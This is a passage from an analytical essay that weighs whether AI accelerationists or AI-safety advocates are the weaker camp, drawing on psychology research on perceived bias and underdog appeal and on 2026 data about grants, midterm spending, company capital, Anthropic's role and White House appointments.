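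Vallone and colleagues proposed two explanations and found support for both. First, someone who believes the truth lies almost entirely on one side will find a balanced report unfair, even if they describe its contents accurately. Second, partisans perceive or remember different contents. When the researchers adjusted for what each student thought the programs contained, the two groups still disagreed about the programs' fairness, so differing perceptions couldn't fully explain the disagreement.

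The students also guessed how the programs would affect neutral viewers. Pro-Israeli students thought 68 percent would become more negative toward Israel, and pro-Arab students thought only 37 percent would. This result bears most directly on underdog claims, because each group believed the coverage was reducing its public support.

Researchers have since found the effect in scores of experiments and surveys on other subjects, but it doesn't always appear. Shortly before the 1980 presidential election, Vallone and colleagues telephoned 160 registered voters, and 66 percent said the media had been fair. Among those who saw a bias, 89 percent thought it went against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate particular articles and found no general tendency to see the articles as hostile. Few of these supporters had strong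 feelings about either man, and the election no longer mattered to most of them.

The effect should therefore be strongest among people who care deeply about AI, and weak or absent among everyone else. In the Stanford experiment, the students on each side who considered themselves best informed also saw the most bias against them. In the AI dispute, the people who complain about the press are mostly well informed and strongly committed. Their expertise makes them worth listening to on AI, but it may not make them better judges of whether a newspaper has treated them fairly.

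Conversation within each camp may make its members feel even weaker. Eveland and Shah (2003) suggested that talking mainly with people who share one's politics could reinforce the belief that the news is biased, and examined this among Republicans using a national survey. Accelerationists and safety advocates both have many podcasts, group chats and conferences where they can share grievances.

Researchers could easily run a version of the Stanford experiment on the AI debate by showing both camps the same documentary, such as *The AI Doc*, and asking which side it favored. If each camp said it favored the other, that would fit the hostile media effect. If both agreed about the slant, the film might really be slanted. The original experiment couldn't show which side was right about the Beirut coverage. Neutral students' ratings were closer to those of the pro-Israeli students, but only if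 the neutral students knew little about the conflict. The ratings of better-informed neutral students fell about midway between the two sides.

### Competing over who has suffered more

In *When suffering begets suffering*, Noor, Shnabel and colleagues define "competitive victimhood" as the effort by groups in violent conflict to establish that they have suffered more than their adversaries. They argue that it escalates conflicts and makes peace harder to reach.

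Halabi, Noor and Dovidio's *Replicating What Motivates Conflicting Groups to Engage in Competitive Victimhood* measured competitive victimhood among 205 Jewish and 152 Arab citizens of Israel in April 2020. Participants rated nine statements from 1 to 7, including that their group suffered more economic discrimination than the other and that politicians represented its interests less well. Arab participants, the disadvantaged group, averaged 5.16. Jewish participants averaged 2.94, well below the midpoint, so on the whole they didn't claim to be the greater victims. An earlier study with the same questions found a similar gap, with averages of 5.57 and 3.00.

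Among both Arabs and Jews, people who wanted their group to have more power tended to claim more victimhood, with correlations of 0.70 for Arabs and 0.57 for Jews. People who wanted the other group to see theirs as moral also claimed more victimhood, but this desire did not help predict those claims once Halabi and colleagues accounted for the desire for power. They recruited participants through social media. They also measured everything at one time, so wanting power might lead people to claim victimhood, or feeling like a victim might lead them to want power.

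In these results, the weaker group felt far more hard done by than the stronger one, so the two sides of a dispute may not feel equally wronged. If the same held for AI, an anonymous survey of the two camps might help show which was weaker, even though their leaders' public complaints don't. But in *Powerful victims*, Bloy, Halperin and colleagues directly compared high-power and low-power groups in two studies and concluded that competitive victimhood changes with the context.

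Competitive victimhood fits the AI dispute less well than the other findings do. Neither camp has suffered anything like a war, and they argue mostly over deaths that haven't happened, whether of patients whom a delayed technology might have saved or of everyone if AI goes badly wrong. The concept fits best in quarrels over who bullied whom, where we would expect people to answer a complaint of mistreatment with a larger complaint of their own. Sacks did something like this when he denied that the White House was targeting Anthropic and said that Anthropic had started the fight. Cases in which one camp acknowledged the other's injuries without adding its own would be evidence against this explanation.

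### Why people claim to be the underdog

These findings concern what people believe about their own side. Separate research on audiences gives both camps a reason to describe themselves as weak, whether or not they believe it.

*The Appeal of the Underdog* (Vandello, Goldschmied and Richards, 2007) reports four studies. In the first, American participants considering a future Olympic contest preferred countries that had won fewer medals in the past. In the second, participants read the same essay about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict with one of two maps. One map made the Palestinian territories look small beside Israel, and the other made Israel look small beside its Arab neighbors. Participants gave more support to whichever side looked small on their map.

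HonestReporting, a group that monitors the news for bias against Israel, has published figures for the map study, taken from a blogger's summary. It reports that 53 percent were more supportive of the Palestinians when Israel looked large, and 76.7 percent were more supportive of Israel when it looked small. If these secondhand figures are right, changing the map changed many people's sympathies, but only 62.1 percent of those who saw the small Israel thought of it as the underdog, so some must have had other reasons for supporting it.

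The other two studies help explain the effect. Participants thought an underdog team tried harder, and liked it more for that reason. They supported a team that was unlikely to win, unless it had more resources than its opponent. A rich team expected to lose apparently doesn't count as an underdog. Kim, Allison and colleagues (2008) likewise found that people side with underdogs only under certain conditions, in the four studies of *Rooting for (and then Abandoning) the Underdog*.

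People also care about why somebody is behind. In *The Attractive Underdog*, Michniewicz and Vandello (2013) had 78 people read about a job applicant who had an advantage or a disadvantage, through either a fair or an unfair process. Participants found the unfairly disadvantaged applicant more attractive and more suitable as a date than the fairly disadvantaged one. Judging dates is very different from judging AI policy, but the result suggests that a camp gains little by saying it is losing unless it also says the contest is rigged.

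Both camps argue as one would expect if a rich underdog gets no sympathy. Accelerationists point to the safety camp's donors, and safety advocates point to the industry's political spending. Accelerationists also accuse the safety camp of cheating through regulatory capture, while safety advocates accuse the industry of cheating through intimidation. A short phrase can also be enough to convey a disadvantage. *Evidence for Cross-Cultural Support for the Underdog* gives "mom and pop" operation and "the little guy" as examples, and "startup" probably works the same way in Silicon Valley.

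The underdog label seems to do political candidates little harm. Goldschmied and Vandello (2009), in *The Advantage of Disadvantage*, found that people saw candidates called underdogs as warmer than frontrunners and no less competent. Supporters were also more likely than others to see their candidate as the underdog, so they may come to believe the description that helps them.

Speakers have reasons to sound either weak or strong when they address their own side. In six studies with 1,889 participants, *Calling gevald on the emergence of negative election forecasts in partisan communications* found that people making election forecasts for others who shared their views usually gave good news, but that negative framing could lead most of them to predict defeat. This could explain why the same camp announces that its opponents are finished and then warns that those opponents are about to take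 over. A warning of defeat is therefore poor evidence that the speaker feels weak, since the speaker may only want to rouse supporters.

Underdogs can lose their advantage when they use violence. In *Moral Judgments of the Powerless and Powerful in Violent Intergroup Conflicts*, Vandello, Michniewicz and Goldschmied found that people judged a fictitious country's violence more leniently when the country was small and weak. But when people read about Israel building settlements in Palestinian territory, they judged Israel's actions as more moral if the Palestinians resisted violently rather than peacefully. Similarly, the attack on Altman's home could reduce sympathy for the safety camp among people who connect the camp to the attack, as OpenAI's Lehane did when he blamed "doomers".

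All of this concerns sympathy, which isn't the same as trust. People can feel sorry for a small nonprofit and still doubt its forecasts about AI. Most participants also had no stake in the result, while people deciding what to think about AI may stand to lose a job or a pension. A direct test would give people the same warning about AI and vary only whether the text called its author a "doomer" or a researcher, or whether it mentioned that a billionaire had paid for the work. If neither change affected how much people believed the warning, both camps would be wasting a lot of effort on labels and donor lists.

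### Feeling weaker and being weaker

A bias can explain why people feel weak without showing that they are wrong. Hansson and colleagues could call their losers mistaken only because they had set up the contest and knew the true split. No one designed the contest over AI in this way, and one camp may really have less money or fewer allies in government. Its members would then be right to feel weaker, even if they felt that way because they remembered only their defeats.

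The feeling also changes with events. In January 2026, a year into Donald Trump's second term, 60 percent of Republicans told Pew that their side was winning, up from 15 percent two years earlier. The share of Democrats who said so fell from 36 percent to 10 percent, the lowest that Van Green reports for either party. A fixed bias can't produce changes that large, so most of the change must come from people noticing who holds power.

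If accelerationists are like other partisans, they should have felt much stronger once Sacks and Krishnan had jobs in the White House. But Sacks made his best-known complaints about Anthropic and the "Doomer Industrial Complex" while he worked there. He may have been thinking of the places where his side was still losing, such as California's legislature and the opinion polls, or he may have found the complaint useful. Or he may have been like most Democrats under Biden, who told Pew they were losing while their party held the presidency.

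## What the money shows

The safety camp has far more grant money than its opponents, and the two camps spent roughly similar amounts on the 2026 midterm elections. The capital that AI companies raise from investors is far larger than the grants or the election spending. These comparisons depend on how one classifies Anthropic, which warns about dangerous AI while building some of the most capable models. Sacks complained about the grants that pay for work on AI risk, and safety advocates complained about the industry's super PACs, but neither mentioned the companies' capital.

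### Grants for work on AI risk

In October 2026 Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose research Sacks had used for his "Doomer Industrial Complex" post, published a new map of the funding for work on AI risk. The funding totaled about $2.88 billion. About $2.03 billion of that, or 70 percent, came from Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy.

Weiss-Blatt's $2.88 billion total combines past grants, transfers between organizations, and commitments that funders expect to make, so not all of it has been spent. Transfers can inflate such a total. If a foundation gives $10 million to a second funder, which passes it on to a laboratory, counting both steps gives $20 million. Funders can also change their minds about future commitments. Weiss-Blatt is a critic of the safety camp, and a large total suits her argument.

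The new total is nearly three times the $1 billion that Fortune (2025) reported when Sacks made his charge. In a post saved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt explained how she had reached a figure of that size. She took two summaries of public data, one totaling $500 million and the other $883 million, and added $665 million for the Future of Life Institute, which neither summary included. This gave her totals of about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, with the institute making up 57 percent of the first and 43 percent of the second.

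Coefficient Giving's own figures suggest that much of the increase since then is real. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. The three years total about $1.5 billion, which leaves roughly $500 million of Weiss-Blatt's figure for earlier years and other kinds of grant, perhaps including policy work. Her figure for Coefficient is therefore plausible, though part of the money was planned but not yet committed when she published it.

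Critics sometimes quote broader totals. Compact put the 2025 giving of six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism at $1.25 billion. But effective altruists also give to other causes, and Coefficient funds global health and farm animal welfare, so this figure doesn't measure AI safety funding.

Sacks was right that a few donors pay for much of the safety camp, but the largest recent grants give little support to his claim that their money turned the public against AI. Coefficient's biggest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization that does alignment research. Coefficient also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. Alignment research seems unlikely to make voters angry about data centers. Smaller grants may still have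 paid for persuasion, though, and the Epoch grant fits Krishnan's complaint that safety donors fund much of the forecasting.

The safety camp doesn't seem to be short of money, as an underdog usually would be. Coefficient said that staff time was the main limit on its growth, and that there were more promising projects than people to work on them. It approved an initial $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first talking to him.

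A camp that gets most of its money from one funder is still vulnerable, because that funder could lose interest or make a bad decision that nobody else has the money to correct. According to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*, the policy writer Anton Leicht wants the safety camp to diversify its funding and approach before employees of AI companies start giving away the money they make from share offerings.

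Nobody seems to have mapped accelerationist philanthropy in the same way. Accelerationists have less need of philanthropy, because investors will pay people to build AI in the hope of a profit, while much of the work on how AI might go wrong has no customers.

### Who paid for the midterm campaigns

Accelerationists had the first big super PAC, Leading the Future. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, including pledges, to support candidates who favor light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its founders modeled it on Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to reward friendly candidates in both parties and punish hostile ones.

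Molly White tracks these groups' filings in her newsletter, Citation Needed. Her *Leading the Future* reports that the network's super PACs raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million in 50 races. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million between them. These four people supplied more than 90 percent of the money raised. If relying on a handful of rich donors makes a movement artificial, as Sacks argued about the safety camp, then the main campaign against AI regulation is artificial too.

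The network may have had more money than its filings show. In April 2026 it announced that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). One affiliate, Build American AI, is a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog alleges breaks federal disclosure rules.

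Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. They also reported that a spokesman for the investor Ron Conway had said Conway regretted giving to it. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI staff revolted. Hashim and Irwin write for Transformer, whose coverage reportedly helped provoke the revolt, but other outlets also reported the withdrawal.

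The largest network on the safety side is Public First, which was formed to counter Leading the Future and wants stronger safeguards. Its super PACs raised $12.9 million and spent $23.3 million, according to Citation Needed. Reported spending is probably higher than reported donations because committees must report most election spending within days but can report donations months later.

Anthropic has disclosed giving $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit parent of Public First. By June 2026 the nonprofit had also received $30 million from undisclosed sources, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. Anthropic's disclosed gift was therefore 40 percent of the $50 million. Citation Needed's *Networks* describes the network as funded mainly by Anthropic, but the known figures don't establish this. Outsiders can't assess how much influence the undisclosed sources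 have over Public First.

Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic also barred Public First Action from using Anthropic's money on elections. The condition probably matters less than it seems, because Anthropic's money can pay for the nonprofit's staff and policy advertisements, which frees other donors' money for candidates. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First network.

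Meta had put $45 million into one committee and $20 million into another, but both were dormant in June. Through two other committees, it had spent $1.9 million on state races in Texas and Illinois. On the safety side, Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by technology workers, raised a combined $11.7 million for its super PAC and nonprofit. A newer group, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending.

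*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the midterms, according to an analysis given exclusively to Axios. The total includes personal donations by researchers, among them an OpenAI employee, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe. No equivalent total exists for accelerationists' personal donations, so comparing the $48 million with Leading the Future's $37.6 million overstates the safety camp's relative spending. Even so, the safety camp was plainly more than a few campaigners whom the industry outspent at will.

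Many alarming totals for the industry count unspent money. *Election 2026* (2026), a tracker from Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the big technology companies, covered 17 committees in June. They had spent about $54 million of the more than $237 million they had raised. AI money was also a modest part of the money in the election. The four main super PACs aligned with the two parties raised $714.6 million between January 2025 and June 2026, according to Issue One, nearly nine times what Leading the Future's super PACs raised.

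### What the campaign money bought

Headlines after the election reported that the technology industry spent $250 million on its campaign, a total that combines cryptocurrency and AI. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes $170 million of it to cryptocurrency. AI super PACs spent the other $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The $79 million includes spending by both accelerationists and the AI safety camp, so accelerationists spent less than that.

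The industries' defeat also looks different when crypto and AI spending are counted separately. The morning after the vote, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called so far. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. But more than $64 million of the losing money, about 86 percent, came from crypto groups trying to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate, and AI regulation wasn't their concern in that race.

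The AI groups have a limited record in close races. Leading the Future's largest general election spending was $5.2 million, by the tracker's latest count, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". In North Carolina's 1st District, Leading the Future spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win the Republican primary. Guardrails Alliance then spent $612,000 against Buckhout, who lost in November.

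Public First had mixed results. It spent $600,000 opposing Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado, and Evans lost. But it spent $960,000 on Rhett Marques in a Republican primary in Alabama, and Marques lost the general election in a district redrawn to favor his party. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, backed losing Republicans in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas. White describes its Kansas advertisement as promoting AI while warning that politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit".

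Public First overstated the results when it called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Democrats won control of Congress, as Chow wrote in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026), and Stan notes that in the closest races, most of the Republicans backed by either AI network lost. Leading the Future had spent half its money supporting Republicans. Voters' anger about data centers may well have hurt Graham, but he could have lost without it, since Democrats also took a Senate seat in Kansas that year.

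The super PACs can claim much more success. Fairshake's spokesman said that its network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. White found that the network won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future followed a similar strategy, spending about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Shortly before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

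A high win rate in safe seats doesn't show that the money changed any result. But the money wasn't necessarily wasted, because a member of Congress with a safe seat may vote on AI for decades. Leading the Future had supported more than 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans by October. It said that regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate, and that anyone serious about safety should therefore be building a broad coalition. The crypto and AI industries did better in the primaries than in November. According to White's *Election results*, they got the result they wanted in 80 of the 88 seats where they spent money in earlier primaries. Whether the spending bought influence depends on how the winners vote and whether they would have voted that way without it.

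### The campaign over Alex Bores

The June primary in New York's 12th District is the clearest case of donors spending money without getting the result they wanted. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's bill to regulate advanced AI. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him, and Public First spent between $13 million and $15 million supporting him, depending on the count. Together the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against him, about 42 percent of their total primary spending.

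Bores lost to Micah Lasher, even though the safety camp had outspent its opponents. Leading the Future had spent $8.2 million to defeat Bores, but the winner also supported regulation. Lasher had campaigned on AI safety, and he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

Leading the Future may have been spending to warn other politicians. A politician who watches a colleague face millions of dollars in hostile advertising may decide to leave AI alone, and election results wouldn't show that effect. White argues that much of Fairshake's power in Congress came from this kind of fear. If Leading the Future works the same way, its unspent money matters too, and it still had just over $20 million after the election.

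The threat also created opponents. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began donating after he saw Leading the Future's early fundraising. He feared that politicians would say nothing if a "very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" would go after them. Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny. By October Sam Altman had concluded that his own industry's political money, a good deal of it from his company's president, was clearly not working.

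### The capital behind AI companies

All of these sums are small compared with what investors put into AI. OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round in 2026, as thezvi noted in *AI #162*. That is 42 times the total on Weiss-Blatt's map, which includes projected commitments. Technology analyst Evans (2026) reports that the four biggest platform companies had announced $650 billion in AI investment by February, about 225 times the map's total.

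Most of this capital pays for chips, data centers and staff. It isn't political money in the usual sense, but it affects the point in dispute, how fast to build AI, more directly than political money does. An investor who pays for a data center speeds up AI development without having to persuade anybody, while a safety donor has to pay for research or advocacy and hope that it persuades somebody to be more careful.

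The companies could also outspend any opponent on elections or lobbying, but so far they have used very little of their capital this way. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* counted $60 million in corporate political contributions from Big Tech and AI through March 2026, compared with $189 million from cryptocurrency companies. The $60 million is less than 0.01% of the $650 billion. Companies can also lobby all year and in private, and one that employs thousands of people in a senator's state may get a meeting without donating anything.

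Money is the best evidence for the safety camp's claim to be the underdog, but only if Anthropic isn't part of that camp. In November 2026 Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The closing share price on the day of the offering valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

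### Which side Anthropic is on

The table gives a rough tally for each way of counting Anthropic. The industry's election figures combine Leading the Future's spending with Meta's. The safety camp's figures start from the $48 million that Curi reported, which is assumed to include Public First. Tallies that exclude Anthropic from the safety camp also exclude all of Public First's $23.3 million.

| Kind of money | Anthropic as safety camp | Anthropic as industry | Anthropic as neither |
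|---|---|---|---|
| Grants for work on AI risk | Safety $2.9 billion, industry no known total | Safety $2.9 billion, industry no known total | Safety $2.9 billion, industry no known total |
| Spending on the 2026 midterms | Safety $48 million, industry $40 million | Safety $25 million, industry $63 million | Safety $25 million, industry $40 million |
| New capital for OpenAI and Anthropic | Safety $81 billion, industry $122 billion | Safety almost none, industry $203 billion | Safety almost none, industry $122 billion |

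The safety camp leads in grants however one counts. In the midterms, it narrowly outspent the industry if Anthropic is counted as part of the safety camp. Counting Anthropic as industry instead means the industry spent two and a half times as much as the safety camp. That overstates the effect of moving Anthropic, since other donors funded part of Public First, and the totals run to different dates. But the safety camp's lead is small enough that reclassifying a modest amount of the spending would reverse it.

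The comparison of company capital depends most on which camp Anthropic belongs to. If it belongs to the safety camp, that camp raised two thirds as much as OpenAI did. But adding the platform companies' $650 billion would put the industry far ahead again. Some of those companies would also be funding both sides, since Anthropic's largest private investors reportedly include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as Shultz noted in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (2026).

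There are decent arguments for counting Anthropic as part of the safety camp and for counting it as part of the AI industry. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls it "basically an EA organization" and says that Amodei was among the very first effective altruists. White puts it in the "self-described 'AI safety' faction" of AI money. But Anthropic also sells AI, competes with OpenAI for customers and answers to shareholders, and critics suspect that the rules it favors would help its business.

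It makes more sense to classify each sum by what it pays for than to classify the company. Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action supports regulation, so it counts as safety camp money. The $81 billion will mostly help Anthropic build and run more capable models. Some of it will pay for safety research, and Anthropic's leaders may be right that the world is better off with a careful company at the frontier. But training more powerful models speeds up AI whatever the company's leaders believe. Counted this way, the safety camp is well ahead in grants, is about level in election spending, and has almost none of the capital.

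The private wealth of Anthropic's employees is harder to assign to either side, because they haven't yet decided what to do with most of it. Shultz writes that the share offering has created many billionaires and multimillionaires who are effective altruists or sympathetic to the movement. Gifts worth less than 0.2 percent of the company's first-day value would exceed all the money on Weiss-Blatt's map. Coefficient says it is preparing for a possible wave of new donors, though it doesn't know how much they will give or when.

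### Whether the industry has captured effective altruism

Torres and Shultz worry that this money will give effective altruists too much power. Some people who fear advanced AI worry instead that the industry will gain power over effective altruism. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruists are too entangled with AI companies, and too willing to let AI inherit the future, to lead the opposition, and wants "humanists" to lead it. AI Frontiers, the magazine that published Williams's essay, also published one in which Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs.

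Suppose an Anthropic employee has $20 million in company shares and plans to give most of it to AI safety. If the government banned the development of more powerful models, the shares would probably fall, leaving the employee less to give away. The employee could therefore oppose a ban for what looks like an altruistic reason, and charities hoping for the money would have a reason not to campaign for one. Everyone involved could be honest and still have these incentives. Curi mentions Coefficient's close ties to AI executives, especially at Anthropic, which make the worry about these incentives more than hypothetical.

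Some of the evidence from 2026 points the other way. OpenAI's staff helped stop their president from giving another $25 million to Leading the Future. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic donated to the group's opponents, according to Hashim and Irwin. These employees acted against what their companies' leaders or investors wanted, or at least against what would most obviously make them richer.

But they were supporting regulation, and Williams is asking who would *stop* the industry. A rule that makes companies publish safety plans costs Anthropic very little and might even help it, while a ban on superintelligence could destroy most of its value. People may sincerely donate to support the rule and still find reasons to reject the ban, so their donations so far don't refute Williams.

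Effective altruists have answered a similar accusation online. When one campaigner dismissed the movement as hopelessly attached to the AI industry's money and glory, a reader replied that they had given $30,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Another agreed that some effective altruists were making extinction more likely by working on AI, but said it was unfair to blame the rest. Someone else cited a survey in which only 5 percent of users of the movement's main forum wanted to accelerate AI. This is good evidence that most effective altruists don't share the accelerationists' aims, but weaker evidence about the movement's largest donors, whose interests may be quite different from those of forum commenters.

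Anthropic's leaders reject the charge about handing over the future. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favors surrendering human free will, and said that AI should stay subject to democratic processes, as Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). His reply addresses the accusation about his beliefs but not the one about financial interests, which could influence even people who sincerely hold those beliefs.

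If Williams is right, the safety camp's billions are also misleading because the people who want to stop AI can't count on them. A campaigner for a ban could truthfully claim to be poor while belonging to a camp with nearly $3 billion behind it. If many of the new donors at Anthropic use their shares to fund campaigns for a halt, which would threaten the value of the shares they still hold, Williams will have been wrong about them. If they fund only research and the kinds of regulation Anthropic already supports, the charge will be harder to dismiss, though they might just think a ban is a bad idea.

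## What appointments and decisions show

Money gives a camp power only if it changes what somebody in authority does. Who held the posts and who got their way when the camps disagreed are more direct measures. By both, accelerationists gained power when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The safety camp had allies in junior and advisory jobs under Joe Biden and won a presidential order. Under Trump, accelerationists have held senior jobs and mostly got what they wanted from the White House, while the safety camp has won in California, in New York and once in the Senate.

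### The fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was running the Senate's inquiry into how to regulate AI. His three top lieutenants on AI, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had one of these fellows, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require AI developers to get licenses, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and for two committees that were helping to write AI rules.

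This was legal because a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay people who work in Congress or the federal government. Many of Politico's sources still called it a conflict of interest. Some critics feared that the fellows would interest Congress in distant catastrophes and distract it from rules that would restrain technology companies now. Accelerationists worried instead that the fellows would bring in too much regulation.

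Lazzaro described the influence as covert, which is a little unfair, because Open Philanthropy had published a list of the first class, 15 people working on AI or biosecurity, on its website. Some of them went to think tanks and some had nothing to do with AI, so not all of them were in a position to affect AI law.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the fellowship, and its director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered the criticism in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Open Philanthropy had incubated the program and provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class, but Zwetsloot said he had run it independently. Horizon trains fellows part-time for about ten weeks, and then fellows and host offices choose each other. Zwetsloot said Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. He also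 said some fellows who had worked for AI companies were quite critical of them.

That answers the charge that a donor was giving the fellows orders, but a donor may not need to, because a program paid for by people who fear AI will probably attract applicants who fear it too, even if nobody asks them about it. But a senator can ignore a fellow, and if the fellowships were an attempt to take over AI policy in Congress, they achieved little. In May 2024 Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published a "roadmap" for AI policy in which they asked for at least $32 billion a year for research and development and proposed no licensing system. Blumenthal's licensing plan never became law.

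The safety camp got further in the executive branch. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) found several new, well-funded groups, most of them linked to effective altruism and some seeking limits on advanced models. That December, Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, an older think tank with a large grant from Open Philanthropy, had helped draft Biden's executive order on AI. In April 2024 the Commerce Department appointed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute. The institute could test models if companies agreed, but it couldn't stop anyone from releasing one.

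### Accelerationists in the White House

David Sacks was the White House's AI and crypto czar from January 2025 to March 2026. A czar runs no department and needs no Senate confirmation, so the position's influence depends on the president. Sacks had plenty of influence. He was one of three officials who introduced the administration's AI Action Plan in July 2025, and that December Trump asked him to help draft a federal law overriding state AI laws.

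Others from the technology industry took more permanent jobs. Michael Kratsios, who had worked for Peter Thiel's investment firm and the AI company Scale, became the president's science adviser. Jacob Helberg, a former adviser to the head of the software company Palantir, became an under secretary of state. Emil Michael, once a senior executive at Uber, became the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Scott Kupor, a former managing partner at Marc Andreessen's firm a16z, took over the office that manages the federal workforce. Kratsios and Helberg both attended an international summit in Delhi in February 2026, where Kratsios rejected global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

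Sacks also kept technology investments while he made policy. Weiss (2025), in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*, reported from a government ethics memo that Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency holdings after his appointment, at least $85 million of it his own. But in November 2025 the New York Times counted 708 technology investments he still held, at least 449 of them in companies with some connection to AI. The White House had given him ethics waivers that allowed him to work on matters that could affect those investments.

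The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) accuses Sacks of steering AI policy to the industry's benefit. Sacks called the Times article a "nothing burger" and said he had debunked its accusations in detail before it appeared. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the ethics rules and that the job had cost him money. Both sides could be right about the facts, since an official can follow every rule and still own shares that gain from his policies. His motives matter less than his job to the question of who holds power. Sacks, who accused the safety camp of capturing regulators, was himself shaping federal AI policy and had a large stake in the industry.

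Sacks gave up the post when his time as a temporary government employee ran out. The Daily Signal put the limit at 130 days, which he hadn't served consecutively. He became co-chair, with Kratsios, of the president's council of science and technology advisers. Reuters reported that he could make recommendations on a wider range of subjects in that role. The council's other members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Andreessen. Less than two years earlier, Andreessen had complained that Washington wanted to shut his startups out of AI.

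These officials don't all agree. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) found that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had been quietly encouraging some oversight. Sacks and Michael were wary of anything that might slow development or reduce competition. In October 2026 Trump gave Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the job of reconciling them. Clayton heads a new task force with Michael, Kupor and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Trump said the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). None of the four came from an organization in the safety camp.

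### Ten decisions

The table lists ten decisions on which the camps mostly disagreed. The columns for each camp give its usual position, though both camps had dissenters.

| Decision | Accelerationists wanted | Safety camp wanted | What happened | Who came closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI order, October 2023 | No special duties for large models | Federal oversight of the most powerful models | Biden required developers to report safety tests | Safety camp |
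| Firing of Sam Altman, November 2023 | Altman back and the directors out | A board able to overrule the company's leaders | Altman returned and three directors left | Accelerationists |
| California's SB 1047, September 2024 | A veto | The governor's signature | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it | Accelerationists |
| Revocation of Biden's order, January 2025 | Repeal | The order kept or strengthened | Trump revoked it on his first day | Accelerationists |
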